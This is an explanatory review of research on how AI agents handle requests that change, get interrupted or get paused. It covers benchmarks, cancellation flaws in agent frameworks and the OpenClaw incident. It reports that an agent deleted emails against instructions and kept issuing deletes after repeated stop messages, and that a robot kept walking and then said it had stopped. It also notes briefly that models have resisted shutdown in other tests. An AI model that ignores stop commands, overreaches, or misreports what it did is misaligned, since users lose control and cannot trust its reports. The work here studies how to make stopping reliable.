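The greater length of the conversations accounts for only a small part of the drop in scores. The average score was 0.778 out of 1 when the full request came in a single message, 0.734 in a control with several turns but no changes to the request, and 0.469 in matching conversations with the same number of turns and changes to the request.

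Zhang and colleagues then tried several remedies on Qwen3.5-122B, using conversations of medium difficulty.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.367 |
| Conversation shortened by a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Conversation shortened in two stages | 0.392 |
| Conversation plus a model's list of current requirements (StateForge) | 0.467 |
| Conversation plus the exact final requirements | 0.549 |
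| Final request only | 0.778 |

Shortening the conversation barely helped, probably because a summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement. A list of current requirements helped more. But even an exact list closed less than half of the gap between the first and last rows, so losing track of the request can't be the only problem. The old conversation seems to lower performance even when the model is given the right requirements.

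Huang and colleagues found something similar with coding agents. They first told five systems that something had changed, then also showed them the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, and removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems. Final success was still only 10.9% to 17.5%, so most failures had some other cause. That cause wasn't a shortage of tokens, because raising the limit from 4 million to 16 million tokens after the change added less than 0.3 points.

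StateForge's specific design may not matter much. Zhang and colleagues compared it with simple recaps that used as many model calls and tokens, and the differences weren't statistically clear. In a separate test with delivery, shopping and travel tools, the agent's partial-credit score fell by 0.103 when the request changed during the conversation. The drop disappeared when the user repeated the complete final request at the end. Repeating the full request may be a useful precaution, though the test used only one model.

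Other explanations remain guesses. Tan and colleagues suggest that some models defer to the user's code. Across nine models, those that revised the user's edits more often did tend to lose less (rank correlation 0.80), but an agent may also leave an edit alone because it never noticed the conflict. Zou and colleagues attribute many web failures to outdated assumptions. The Randyland case fits that explanation, but they don't report how many failures do.

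### Training agents on revised requests

Training can improve how well a model keeps track of a changing request. Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to maintain the list of current requirements for a much larger agent. The small model learned from a stronger model's corrections to its own attempts. This training raised the combined system's score from 0.266 to 0.445, about the same as the 0.428 it achieved when a 122-billion-parameter model kept the list.

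They also trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to do this tracking itself, using examples in which a teacher model reasons explicitly about what has changed. The agent's score rose from 0.296 to 0.461 on changing requests but fell slightly on unchanged ones, from 0.745 to 0.718. The training and test problems were separate but came from the same collection, so it's unclear how well the skill would transfer to other kinds of work.

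*Supersede* (2026) reports a similar gain for agents with limited memory. Fine-tuning nearly doubled a small open model's accuracy on questions where newer information had replaced older information. Using a larger model or a larger memory did not close the gap.

None of these methods trained an agent on changes that arrive after it has started clicking or editing. An agent facing such changes would also have to learn to correct a form it has already filled in or code it has already written. Researchers could create training examples much as the robot experiments did, by interrupting an agent and keeping its successful recoveries. WebArena-Lite has 647 training tasks, but Zou and colleagues wrote interruptions only for the test tasks.

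## What happens when the update arrives while an agent is thinking or acting?

The web agents in InterruptBench received each new message between two actions, when the model was about to read its input anyway. Real users can also send a message while the model is still reasoning or while a tool it called is still running.

A language model can respond only to text in its input. If an update arrives between steps, the software around the model can add it to the input before calling the model again. If it arrives while the model is reasoning, the software can let the model finish first, insert the update into the unfinished reasoning, or stop the model and start again with the revised request. If it arrives while a tool is running, the model is usually idle, so the tool keeps running unless the software cancels it.

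### Messages that wait in a queue

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four settings for a message that arrives during a run:

| Setting | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | The model receives it once the running tools finish, before its next decision |
| Follow-up | It waits until the whole run ends |
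| Collect | It waits until the run ends, then the software merges it with other waiting messages |
| Interrupt | The software aborts the run and starts on the newest message |

Suppose an agent has started a single command that deletes 500 emails in a loop, and the user writes "leave those alone". With the default setting, the model receives this message only after the command has finished. With the follow-up setting, the agent may issue several more delete commands before the model receives it. In both cases the fault lies in how the software delivers messages. The model hasn't disobeyed, because it hasn't yet received the instruction.

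The coding agent in Replit's *Message Queue* also holds follow-up messages until the current turn ends. Users can press "Steer now" to move a message into the active turn, or "Stop" to interrupt that turn.

Besides whether the agent stopped, a test needs to record when the user sent the message, when the message entered the model's input, when the model requested each action and when that action took effect. Without these times, the test can't show whether the agent kept going because the message was delayed in a queue or because the model didn't follow it.

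| What the log shows | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps acting, and the stop message is not yet in the model's input | Message delivery |
| The model requests a forbidden action after the stop message has entered its input | The model |
| The model requested the action before the stop, but it takes effect after the software reports a cancellation | Tool cancellation |
| The user's instruction disappears when the software shortens the conversation | Management of the model's input |

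The tester can confirm the diagnosis with two substitutions. The first replaces the model with a script that always stops when it reads "stop". If actions still continue, the software is at fault. The second gives the real model a saved conversation that already contains the stop message. If the model requests another forbidden action, the model is at fault.

### Actions that finish after a cancellation

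*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks without using a model. In the cancellation test, a short program starts a tool and cancels the run while the tool is working. The tool writes to a log when its action takes effect. The framework fails if the log entry appears after it reports the cancellation.

All six frameworks failed to stop a cancelled tool in at least one configuration. The five Python frameworks failed when the tool ran on a separate worker thread, because they stopped waiting for the thread but it kept working. Three of them cancelled properly when the same tool used Python's asynchronous functions, which the program can interrupt. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, failed even with asynchronous tools. A user can't tell from the "cancel" button whether it will stop the action, because that depends on how a programmer wrote the tool.

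Results varied more for time limits. In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft's Agent Framework, actions could take effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoided the problem by not allowing its time limit to be set on a tool it couldn't interrupt. LlamaIndex Workflows also passed this test.

Pausing can fail in a similar way when an agent requests several actions at once, because a framework may pause one branch for the user's approval while another continues. Khan found this in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did.

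Khan then let four language models plan the actions in LangGraph, using three tasks likely to trigger the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from 44% for GPT-4o to 0% for a DeepSeek model, depending on how each model grouped its requests. Whenever a model grouped them in the risky way, the action went through. This is partly a result of the test's design, which put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches. The problem seems rarer in ordinary work. In customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, none of the 71 batches with an action that needed approval also included a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o sometimes requested two consequential actions together.

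The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause and refuses them after a rejection or cancellation. With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. It achieved this by holding back the actions the models requested, without making the models any better at following instructions. SoundGate can stop only actions that go through it, so a tool that a programmer forgets to connect can still run after a stop.

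### The OpenClaw inbox

In the best-known case of an agent ignoring a stop message, the agent had probably lost its instructions and the message was probably delivered poorly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway.

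Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described her screenshots. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing delete commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini running it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, she then killed the processes there.

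Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) refers only to an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshots targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, so that command alone would not have emptied the inbox.

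Yue explained that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation to fit within the model's limits. The shortened version no longer contained her instruction to wait, so the agent started deleting. However well a model is trained, it can't follow an instruction that is missing from its input.

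Yue sent the later messages after the deletions had begun, so compaction doesn't explain why they failed. OpenClaw probably didn't recognize them as commands. A test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Yue's post, added phrases that abort a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The entry for this change doesn't mention Yue, but the timing and wording strongly suggest a response to her case. Before the change, the software would probably have treated these phrases as ordinary messages and either queued them or passed them to the model.

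The public accounts include no log of when each message reached the model. The failure was entirely in the software if the messages waited in a queue, but the model also failed if it received them and then requested more deletions. Models have acted to avoid being shut down in some other tests, but these accounts contain no evidence of that here.

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's stop messages as abort phrases, but the phrase must be the whole message. A panicking user who writes "stop, those are my tax records" may not trigger the abort, because the extra words make it an ordinary message. A stop button avoids this problem because the software doesn't have to interpret any words.

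### New information in the middle of reasoning

Inserting a message directly into a model's reasoning avoids the wait, but the model may not use it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with maths and programming problems. The paper appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, but its main results cover three fairly small open-weight models from 2025: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2.

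The researchers first let each model solve a problem without interruption and measured the length of its reasoning. They then cut that reasoning off at points from 10% to 90% of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. If q is the problem, r the reasoning so far and u the update, the model produces the rest of its reasoning, r′, and an answer, a′:

M(q, r, u) → (r′, a′).

Each update changes the correct answer, so a model that ignores it should get the problem wrong. In one programming problem, the original text gives the range of a jury's scores as 0 to y, and the update corrects it to 1 to y. To check that the updates were necessary, the researchers gave models the altered problems without them, and the models almost never produced the answers that are correct after the update.

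As with robots, late changes did the most harm. Updates that arrived late in the reasoning lowered performance by up to 60%. The models often doubted that the update was genuine and carried on with the original problem, even though their instructions told them to expect updates from the user. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. When the update came 30% of the way through, they attribute roughly 80% of the resulting errors to self-doubt, though GPT-OSS showed very little of it.

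They also tested requests for a quicker answer, which shorten the model's reasoning without changing the problem.

| Message | Main failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reasoning and answer now | Reasoning leakage | The model continues its reasoning inside the answer, which can be up to ten times as long as usual |
| Please answer faster | Panic | The model abandons its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer |
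| The problem has changed | Self-doubt | The model questions the update and continues with the old problem |

Leakage means that a user who asks for an immediate answer may not get one. On programming problems, models often hid the extra reasoning in code comments. Panic lowered accuracy by up to 30% on the harder problems but had little effect on easier ones. A model that had already done most of its reasoning could take longer to finish when asked to hurry, because it spent time considering the request.

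The researchers reduced self-doubt by inserting a sentence after each update, in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This fixed the problem on the two easier maths sets and helped on the harder maths and programming problems. A paraphrase of the sentence worked about as well. With this addition, continuing usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again. For instance, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning on the programming problems, even after late updates.

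Some doubt is sensible in a real agent, though, because a web page or file might contain text that imitates a user message. The software should add such a sentence only when it can confirm where the update came from.

These experiments inserted a single update and involved no tools. The researchers couldn't run them on most commercial models, whose providers don't let outsiders edit reasoning in progress. The results also don't apply directly to products that hold a message until the model has finished reasoning. In those products, the model reads the update normally but may first spend several minutes on a request the user no longer wants.

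### Replacing a run without losing its useful work

The remaining option is to stop the model and restart it with the revised request. This avoids asking the model to repair half-finished reasoning, but the server may take time to stop the old run, and the new run may repeat work it could have reused.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, describe RETIRE, an NVIDIA system that reduces both problems. In their example, a coding agent is reading a large set of files when the user asks it to keep the existing interface and change only the code behind it. The old plan is now useless, but the new one needs the same files, and the server already holds intermediate results from processing them (the KV cache).

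RETIRE replaces the old run in five steps:

1. **Advance.** The server gives the revised run a new version number and rejects any further output with the old number, including text already waiting in a queue.
2. **Fence.** It launches no more work for the old run, brings running work to a safe stopping point and prevents that run from changing stored results that the new one will use.
3. **Align.** It finds the longest opening passage that the old and new inputs share, and checks that the stored results for this passage are complete and valid.
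4. **Resume.** The new run starts from those results and processes only the rest of its input.
5. **Reclaim.** The server frees the old run's memory once its last operations finish, while the new run is already working.

RETIRE blocks output from the old run before the run has physically stopped, which matters because a graphics processor can't always abandon an operation halfway through. In 18 trials with vLLM, a common program for running language models, an ordinary abort let 170 obsolete tokens reach the user, while RETIRE let none through.

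The time to the new run's first token has different parts under the two approaches:

ordinary restart = time for the old run to stop + time to process the whole new input;

RETIRE = time to reach a safe stopping point + time to check the shared results + time to process the rest.

Zhang and colleagues measured the savings with an input of 8,192 tokens. The revision arrived 1.1 seconds after the server began processing the input and left 90% of the tokens unchanged.

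| Method | Median time to first new token | Median reduction in paired trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abort and restart | 1,127 ms | – |
| Faster stopping only | 1,068 ms | 5.6% |
| Reuse of valid results only | 1,011 ms | 10.3% |
| Both | 951 ms | 17.1% |

The two savings are almost exactly additive, but together they come to less than a fifth of a second, which a user would hardly notice. The benefit was larger when the server was partway through a long block of input, where RETIRE cut the time to stop the old run from 3.2 seconds to 0.13 and the whole changeover from 14.6 seconds to 9.9.

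Keeping old results helped only when the server would otherwise have lost them. When vLLM's own cache still held the shared passage, RETIRE was 1% to 2% slower. When other requests had pushed the passage out of memory, RETIRE produced the first new token up to 6.87 times as fast, counting only the time after those requests had finished. Measured from the interruption, the largest speedup was 1.19 times.

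RETIRE helps most when revisions come in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues took a one-month record of coding-agent use, which contained 751 cases where an aborted turn led to a new task in the same thread within an hour. They replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes, when three threads had eight revisions each, and repeated the test three times.

| Replay of the busiest two minutes | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
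|---|---|---|
| Obsolete tokens delivered | 40,499 | 0 |
| Final requests that produced any output | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Useful tokens per second | 9.8 | 54.0 |
| Median wait for the first useful token | 87 seconds, for the three that produced output | 0.4 seconds |

With ordinary aborts, unfinished old runs piled up and took computing power from requests that users still wanted. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the busiest two minutes of a month and used an artificial workload in which old and new inputs had nothing in common. In normal use, generation is only about 1% slower when nobody interrupts.

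RETIRE controls what the server does, so it can block a tool request that the old run has written but the server hasn't delivered. It can't stop a tool that is already running, and Zhang and colleagues leave such actions to the agent's own software. In the OpenClaw case, RETIRE could have blocked further delete requests once the software had recognized a stop, but the software seems not to have recognized one.

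### How often people interrupt

Interruptions are common enough to matter in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted 5% of turns when they had about 10 sessions of experience, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

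Experienced users also let the agent work without step-by-step approval more often. New users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This makes reliable interruption more important, because users can no longer reject each action before it happens.

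Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% to change the requirements. If those shares are similar for new and experienced users, people interrupt to add context or make a correction in about one turn in 35 to 60, and to change the requirements in about one turn in 200 to 400.

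These figures describe one company's coding product in late 2025 and early 2026, and a model assigned the reasons. They probably don't count people who wait for a turn to end before changing their request. Still, they suggest that tests of coding agents should give corrections and missing details at least as much attention as complete changes of goal.

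## What happens to work already done, and can a paused task be resumed?

An agent is organizing a company dinner in Lisbon. It has compared hotels, drafted a schedule, booked rooms, emailed the guests and paid a caterer a non-refundable deposit. Then the user moves the dinner to Porto. How the agent should handle each finished step depends on whether it can undo that step.

| Finished step | Can the agent take it back? | After the city changes |
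|---|---|---|
| Compared hotels | There is nothing to take back | Search again in Porto |
| Drafted a schedule | Yes, exactly | Restore or rewrite the file |
| Booked rooms | Partly: it can cancel for a fee | Secure rooms in Porto, then cancel |
| Emailed the guests | Partly: it can send a correction | Send the new details |
| Paid the deposit | No | Tell the user that the money is gone |

The order of these repairs matters too. If the agent cancels the Lisbon rooms first and Porto turns out to be full, the guests have nowhere to stay. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes frontier models making this mistake with flights, cancelling the original booking and then finding no suitable replacement. The emails are more urgent, since a guest might buy a train ticket within the hour. The agent should probably send a short message saying that the city has changed and details will follow, rather than wait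 until the new rooms are confirmed.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions in much the same way:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file or searching a database, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. The agent can delete a file it has created.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as a correction to an email.
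- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of a file.

(The first label is slightly misleading. In computing, an idempotent action is one that has no further effect when repeated, and some such actions do change things.)

The idea of compensation comes from database research in the 1980s. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a "saga" breaks a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that can undo its side effects. Several agent systems now do something similar. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails.

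Zhai and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility. If a new request conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, somebody has to bear the burden of compensating for it. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the request. Using a more capable model doesn't remove either constraint once the action has happened.

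This follows almost directly from the definitions, as they acknowledge in their proof, but it is useful to designers, who can add a cancellation function to a tool or have the agent leave irreversible steps until last. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions before they run and requiring explicit authorization for any that the system can't compensate for. Under that rule, the agent in the dinner example would have asked before paying the deposit, and the user might have mentioned that the city was still undecided.

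Their other main result concerns how far back an agent should go. They define the cost of adapting to a revision as

cost = compensation + abandoned work.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the agent should return to the step just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. Returning to a later step would leave that action in place, and returning to an earlier one would discard work that was still good.

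The proof assumes that the agent picks a single point and abandons everything after it, which can be wasteful. If the agent ordered place cards with the guests' names after sending the Lisbon emails, the published procedure would cancel the order even though the cards would work just as well in Porto. An agent that reversed only the conflicting steps would keep the order, but it would also have to work out which later steps depended on the ones it reversed.

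### Testing the rollback rule

Zhai and colleagues tested their method, the Revision Absorber, on StreamBench, a set of three simulated jobs: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Each job has 12 to 15 steps. They set the share of available tools that were idempotent or reversible at 100%, 75%, 50% or 25%. The request changed immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and the change contradicted that action. For example, the user might ask for an outdoor barbecue just after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner.

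The main agent was DeepSeek-V3, and another copy of DeepSeek's model scored the results from 1 to 5. Each approach had 144 runs.

| Response to the change | Quality (1–5) | Finished steps discarded | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0.00 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Rolled back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
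| Carried on with the new request added | 2.78 | 0.00 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0.00 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

Rolling back gave about the same quality as restarting and discarded less than a tenth as many steps. But the test's design almost guarantees this saving, because the change always contradicts the action the agent has just taken, so the rollback rule rarely has to undo more than one step. Despite discarding fewer steps, rolling back used 17% more tokens than restarting.

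The evidence that rolling back beats simply carrying on is mixed. Most of the advantage came from revisions that tightened a requirement, such as a new budget limit, where the score rose from 1.92 to 2.72. For additions, the two approaches were level. The breakdown by reversibility is harder to reconcile with the overall result:

| Share of tools that are idempotent or reversible | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
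|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled back | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Restarted | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Carried on | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |

Here rolling back does better than carrying on at only one of the four levels. If the runs were spread evenly, these rows would average 3.13 and 3.09, a much smaller gap than in the main results (3.07 and 2.78).

With Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change (2.08), while restarting scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues suggest that rolling back works only if the agent can replan well afterward. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, so a current model might benefit more, or might repair its own work well enough to need no special procedure. The tools were also simulated, whereas a real hotel might refuse a cancellation or take a day to confirm it.

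### When the agent doesn't know what happened

A user may interrupt an agent while it is booking a hotel room. If the connection closes before the hotel confirms, the agent can't tell whether the booking went through, and trying again might book a second room.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with network faults instead of interruptions. A service completed the agent's action, but the confirmation never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials.

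These figures come from two small Llama models, though Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with commercial ones. Some of the failures were fixed by having the agent attach a unique key to each request, which lets services that support such keys recognize and ignore repeats. This raised recovery from 40% to 100% on a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% on a wire transfer. The keys made no difference on services that don't support them, so an agent interrupted partway through a booking should check the booking's status before doing anything else.

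Rolling back creates a related problem, because the software can erase an action from the agent's record while its effects remain in the world. After compensating, the Revision Absorber cuts the agent's context back to the chosen step. If it emails the guests a correction and then deletes the record of both that email and the original, the agent won't know why a guest replies to ask about Lisbon.

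Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such mismatches in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task, edited the history and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a truthful note about the mistake that included the correct value, the new agent got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history as if the earlier agent had entered the correct value, the new agent had less reason to look for the wrong value, which was still there, and its share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

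A second test, which varied both the record and the database, showed the same pattern. When a change to the database had not taken effect, reporting success instead of failure reduced task completion from 45% to 28%. When the change had taken effect, reporting success raised completion from 38% to 49%. In the first test, the note and the rewritten history differed in truthfulness but also in other ways, such as where the information appeared and who seemed to have supplied it. Even so, a sensible system would keep a short, accurate account of what it had undone and what it couldn't undo.

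### Returning to a paused task

Pausing should be simpler than changing the request, since all the finished work remains useful. But the agent may resume with a shortened history or none at all, or a different agent may take over.

*ContinuityBench* tests whether agents can resume a paused task, using tasks from three existing benchmarks that cover customer service, everyday apps and command-line work. It interrupts GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash at controlled points, then resumes the task from the same partly finished state. The resuming agent receives either no account of the earlier work, a structured summary of it, or the summary plus a full history of actions. Average success fell from 41.7% without an interruption to 28.0% with one.

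The summary alone did better than the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption, which is close enough to an even split that neither looks clearly better. The agents' failures included losing track of their role in the conversation, repeatedly redoing recovery work, and following the old history too closely.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) found a clearer benefit from the full history for coding tasks. They interrupted an agent while it was fixing a bug and gave the unfinished code to a successor. Each of three successor models took over at 181 points, such as after the first edit or the first test result.

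| Successor (bugs fixed, %) | Code only | Full history | Written summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 |
| Gemma | 42.5 | 49.2 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| Devstral | 34.3 | 49.2 | 43.6 | 44.8 |

The full history mainly saved the successor effort. It reduced the median number of actions and tool results by 57% to 59%, while the two kinds of notes reduced it by 20% to 46%. A successor with only the code had to work out what the first agent had tried and often repeated its tests. The full history made the opening prompt about nine times as long as the notes did, but a successor that received it still processed fewer tokens overall than one with only the code.

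These success rates somewhat overstate the successors' ability, because in 61 of the 181 cases the bug was already fixed and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. In the 110 cases where the work was unfinished, successors fixed 13.6% to 23.6% of the bugs when given only the code, and 23.6% to 28.2% with the best form of handover.

The two studies' results may differ because their tasks differ. A log of commands and test results is useful to a programmer, while an old customer-service conversation could distract an agent from what the customer needs now. Neither study changes the request during the pause. When the request changes, more history can be a disadvantage, as Huang and colleagues found with coding agents.

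Restoring a saved checkpoint can also make an agent repeat actions it has already completed. If the software saves the agent's state just before a payment and restores that state just after, the agent may pay again, as happened in all 10 such trials in *ACRFence* (2026). *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a system that avoids these repeats by giving the restored agent the stored responses from its completed actions.

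### Robots that set one task aside for another

A robot has usually moved by the time it returns to a paused task. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIFR, a navigation benchmark built around this problem. A simulated robot works through a list of places or objects to find. Partway through, it receives a more urgent list, which it must complete before returning to the original.

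PIFR has 80,417 episodes, 74,223 for training and 6,194 for evaluation. The episodes follow three structures. In a single interruption, the robot leaves task A for task B and then returns to A. In repeated interruptions, it leaves A for B, returns to A, then leaves for C and returns again. In nested interruptions, C interrupts B, so the robot must finish C, then B, then A.

The next table gives results for PIFR-Rank, Liu and colleagues' method, on types of goal that appeared in training. The rows refer to the three datasets that supplied the tasks. A leg is a single search, which succeeds if the robot stops within 25 cm of a suitable viewpoint. Where there are two returns, the last column lists them separately, as first and second for repeated interruptions and as C to B and B to A for nested ones.

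| Dataset and interruption (success, %) | All legs | First leg of an urgent task | First leg after returning | Each return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG3D, single | 26.7 | 22.5 | 31.4 | – |
| SG3D, repeated | 17.4 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 32.5, 17.5 |
| SG3D, nested | 18.9 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 1.9, 24.5 |
| OVON, single | 51.7 | 49.0 | 49.0 | – |
| OVON, repeated | 47.5 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 53.8, 38.7 |
| OVON, nested | 47.3 | 43.8 | 50.0 | 50.5, 49.5 |
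| GOAT, single | 50.0 | 44.9 | 58.2 | – |
| GOAT, repeated | 43.8 | 38.0 | 55.0 | 44.0, 66.0 |
| GOAT, nested | 49.6 | 48.0 | 60.0 | 56.0, 64.0 |

Returning to the old task doesn't seem especially hard. The robot did better on the first leg after a return than on the average leg in six of the nine rows, but it did worse than average on the first leg of an urgent task in all nine. MTU3D, the strongest existing method that Liu and colleagues tested, shows the same pattern. The difference may arise because the robot has seen more of the building by the time it returns, but the urgent tasks may also begin with harder searches.

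Success also showed no consistent trend between first and second returns, falling on two datasets and rising on the third. The percentages for SG3D and GOAT seem to be based on only about 40 to 50 cases each, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

PIFR leaves out much of what makes an interruption difficult. The robot always finishes its current leg before switching, so it is never interrupted during an action. When it returns to the old list, it receives the next instruction again, so it doesn't have to remember what it was doing. PIFR therefore measures whether a robot can find its next target from a new position. Liu and colleagues report no runs of the same tasks without interruptions, so the results don't show how much the interruption itself hurts performance.

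### Fitting a new request into a running plan

Many new requests don't require the robot to abandon its current task. If it's already heading to the kitchen to wash a cup and the user asks it to wipe the counter there, it can do both in one visit.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed CIRRA, also built CHIRP, a text-based benchmark for such decisions. Each of its 120 episodes describes a household robot's current plan and position, then adds a request. The correct response is to merge the request into the current plan (40 episodes), put it in a queue (47), ask the user to clarify (21) or interrupt the current task (12). Many episodes come in pairs with nearly identical requests but different circumstances, so a system that ignores what the robot is doing will get one of each pair wrong.

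CIRRA handles an ordinary request in four steps:

1. A language model checks whether the action and its location are clear. If not, the robot asks.
2. The software divides the current plan into visits to different places and finds the next visit to the right one.
3. The language model checks whether the new step conflicts with anything planned for that visit. If it does, the software looks for a later visit.
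4. If there is no conflict, the language model scores each possible position for the new step, and the software inserts it at the best one.

The existing steps stay in the same order. Systems that had a language model rewrite the rest of the plan preserved pending steps much less reliably, and the worst system dropped or reordered them in 84 of the 120 episodes.

With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, CIRRA chose the correct response in 74.2% of episodes, compared with 44.2% for the best system that rewrote its plan and 59.2% for a language model asked only to choose among the four responses. With the 32-billion-parameter version, CIRRA reached 91.6% and the plain language model 87.5%, so a stronger model removes most of CIRRA's advantage in choosing a response. With the smaller model, CIRRA had a larger advantage in carrying out merges. It produced a fully correct plan in 75.0% of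 the episodes that called for merging, compared with 22.5% for the plain model.

The benchmark probably favours CIRRA, because the benchmark's correct answers follow the same decision rules as CIRRA. When Zhang and colleagues gave CIRRA a perfect interpretation of each request, it scored 100%. They also tested it in 125 trials on a humanoid robot, where it made the right decision 95.6% of the time, compared with about 77% for the best alternative. They excluded trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object.

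CIRRA's merging procedure keeps every existing step. This protects finished and pending work when the user adds a request, but the procedure can't remove a step when the user changes their mind, for example if they no longer want the cup washed.

### A robot that stopped, and one that only said so

*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests stopping and resuming more directly. Its benchmark has 164 simulated cases in which a humanoid robot guides visitors around places such as showrooms and reception areas. In 15 of these, the visitor tells the robot to stop while it is walking and later asks it to continue to the same destination.

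HODAgent keeps separate records of the overall goal, finished and unfinished subtasks, and recent actions. It also keeps listening while the robot moves. When both systems used the same language model, HODAgent passed 91.5% of all cases and ReAct, a standard agent design that chooses each action from the latest observation, passed 72.6%. With another model, the figures were 84.8% and 75.0%. Chen and colleagues give no separate score for the 15 interruptions, so these results are little evidence of how well either system resumes.

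They describe one of the 15 in detail. A visitor told each robot to stop on the way to a reception-hall entrance and wait for permission to continue. HODAgent cancelled the movement, waited and continued when asked. ReAct kept walking, reached the entrance and only then confirmed that it had stopped. The automatic check of the physical task passed both robots because both had reached the required places. Only the language model that judged service quality failed ReAct.

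Tests of voice assistants have a similar gap. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) notes that few of them check the state of the task after an interruption, and that an assistant can stop talking while an action it requested still goes ahead.

On a physical humanoid, HODAgent handled a spoken correction during movement in 6 of 10 trials. In another episode, a person told the approaching robot to stop. The robot began another 30 cm step towards the person 1.46 seconds later, while the system was still interpreting the words. The robot then abandoned the task. A record of progress can help a robot resume a task, but it doesn't make the robot stop sooner.

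### Restart, patch or roll back?

When a request changes, an agent can restart, patch the current plan or return to an earlier point.

| Response | Main cost | Main risk | Most suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Repeats finished work | Duplicates bookings or messages | The task has barely begun or has had no outside effects |
| Patch | Adds checks and a few corrections | Leaves something outdated in place | The change affects only a few steps |
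| Roll back | Undoes and repeats everything after one point | Undoes work that was still valid | Later steps depend on a choice that is now wrong |

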